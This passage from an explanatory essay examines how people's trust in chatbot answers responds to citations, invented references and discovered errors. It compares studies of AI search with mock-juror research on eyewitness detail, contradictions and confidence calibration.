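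People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 percent. Even those checks may not have involved reading the source, because the website recorded only mouse movements. People still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. One citation raised trust about as much as five, and random citations earned less trust than relevant ones.

By contrast, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references raised trust in an answer and willingness to share it just as much when the links were invented, broken or otherwise invalid as when they were valid. They showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent the adult population of the United States, answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines.

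The two experiments may disagree because their bad references looked different. An address taken from someone else's question is often obviously off the subject, whereas an invented reference usually fits it. In both experiments, people under-reacted, giving credit for citations they had not checked. But when Li and Aral analysed the nine questions separately, references significantly raised trust for only three (inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI), and not for vaccines, healthcare or the other four.

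Mock jurors can give too much credit to details in much the same way. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 experiment by Bell and Loftus in which students read about a criminal trial with two conflicting eyewitnesses. The defence witness said that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. In the versions where the prosecution witness admitted being unable to remember the items, 47 percent of the students voted to convict when the defence witness was vague, and only 6 percent did when the defence witness named the sweets and the drink.

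When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail made no significant difference. The students seem to have been comparing the witnesses' memories, and they judged that the detailed witness remembered the culprit's face better. The sweater experiments described earlier do not support that inference. Detail may matter less to judgments of honesty. Bell reports that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a witness seemed.

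A similar comparison could mislead someone who consults both a chatbot and a doctor. The doctor may correctly say that the medicines lower blood pressure but be unable to name a trial, while the chatbot gives an author, a journal and a year. If the person takes the missing reference as a sign that the doctor knows less, they could trust the chatbot over the doctor because of a citation it invented.

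### Reactions to a discovered error

Jurors who hear that a witness made an error tend to doubt more than the point in question. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, showed 100 students a simulated cross-examination. Students who heard the witness contradict an earlier statement, whether about central or peripheral details, found the witness less credible and the defendant less culpable. Only contradictions about central details led to fewer convictions.

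The students' verdicts are easier to defend than their ratings of the witness. If a witness contradicts herself about something central, at least one version of an important fact is wrong, which is a good reason to hesitate before convicting. Judging by Gilbert and Fisher's memory experiments, a contradiction about a side detail is weak evidence about the accuracy of her other statements. The students who lowered their opinion of a witness over such a detail may have over-reacted, though not enough to detectably change their verdicts.

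A witness's confidence also affects how people react to an error. In an experiment that The Psychologist summarizes, people read about two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not, and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) explain this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* as a judgment about calibration, meaning how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached the same conclusion in two further experiments, in which neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

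This reaction is more reasonable than it may look. If a witness makes a mistake after saying "I think", jurors can still rely on the statements she made without hesitation. But if she makes it in the same certain tone as everything else, her tone no longer helps them tell which of her statements are accurate. Chatbots usually present invented references exactly as they present real ones, so a reader who finds an invented one has the same reason to stop treating a confident format as a sign of accuracy.

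Marking the doubtful statements in a chatbot's answer can evidently reduce trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence passages in orange, and in some answers also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. Trust fell in both cases, though it fell less with both colours. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they also discounted the green passages. In the accident experiment, a cautious witness gained an advantage only after both witnesses' errors came out, whereas nobody told Li and Aral's participants about any errors.

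### Changes in trust after a bad AI answer

People report very different reactions to such errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked chatbot users how false output had changed their trust. Forty-nine percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant loss. These changes are self-reported, and the study did not measure what users believed before and after.

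A user whose trust doesn't change after an error isn't necessarily under-reacting, because they may already have expected such errors. Some participants said their trust depended on the subject. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, particularly in areas they knew nothing about. That approach is close to the independent-confirmation view.

At the other extreme, one participant learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey and reported that "every answer AI has ever given me" now caused insecurity. This reaction extends *falsus in uno* from one witness's testimony to everything a whole class of witnesses has ever said. Some loss of trust was reasonable for someone who hadn't known that chatbots make things up. But one example is weak evidence against any particular earlier answer, and the participant could have checked the ones that mattered.

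The type of error seems to matter as well. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study of chatbot apologies, recorded a complete or future loss of trust in about 18 percent of people's comments on a hallucination and 9 percent of their comments on a factual error. In another 20 percent of the comments on a hallucination, people made their trust conditional on the AI's future performance, which is the most sensible of these reactions if they go on to check that performance.

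In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants who had checked an answer's random citations gave it an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing an irrelevant web address may have cancelled the benefit of having a citation without making people doubt the answer itself. If the address showed that the system attached sources carelessly, participants should have doubted its other citations more than they did. But the comparison is imperfect, because people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to check. The answers were also at most three sentences long, and many may have been correct.

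None of these studies measured how a bad citation affects belief in the other claims of the same answer. An experiment could show people the ten claims about weight-loss medicines, reveal that one citation is invented, and ask how likely each of the other nine claims is to be true. Comparing their estimates with the results of checking all nine would show whether they overreacted or underreacted, and by how much. The experiment could also let participants open the sources, to distinguish people who distrust the nine claims and then check them from people who close the answer without checking.
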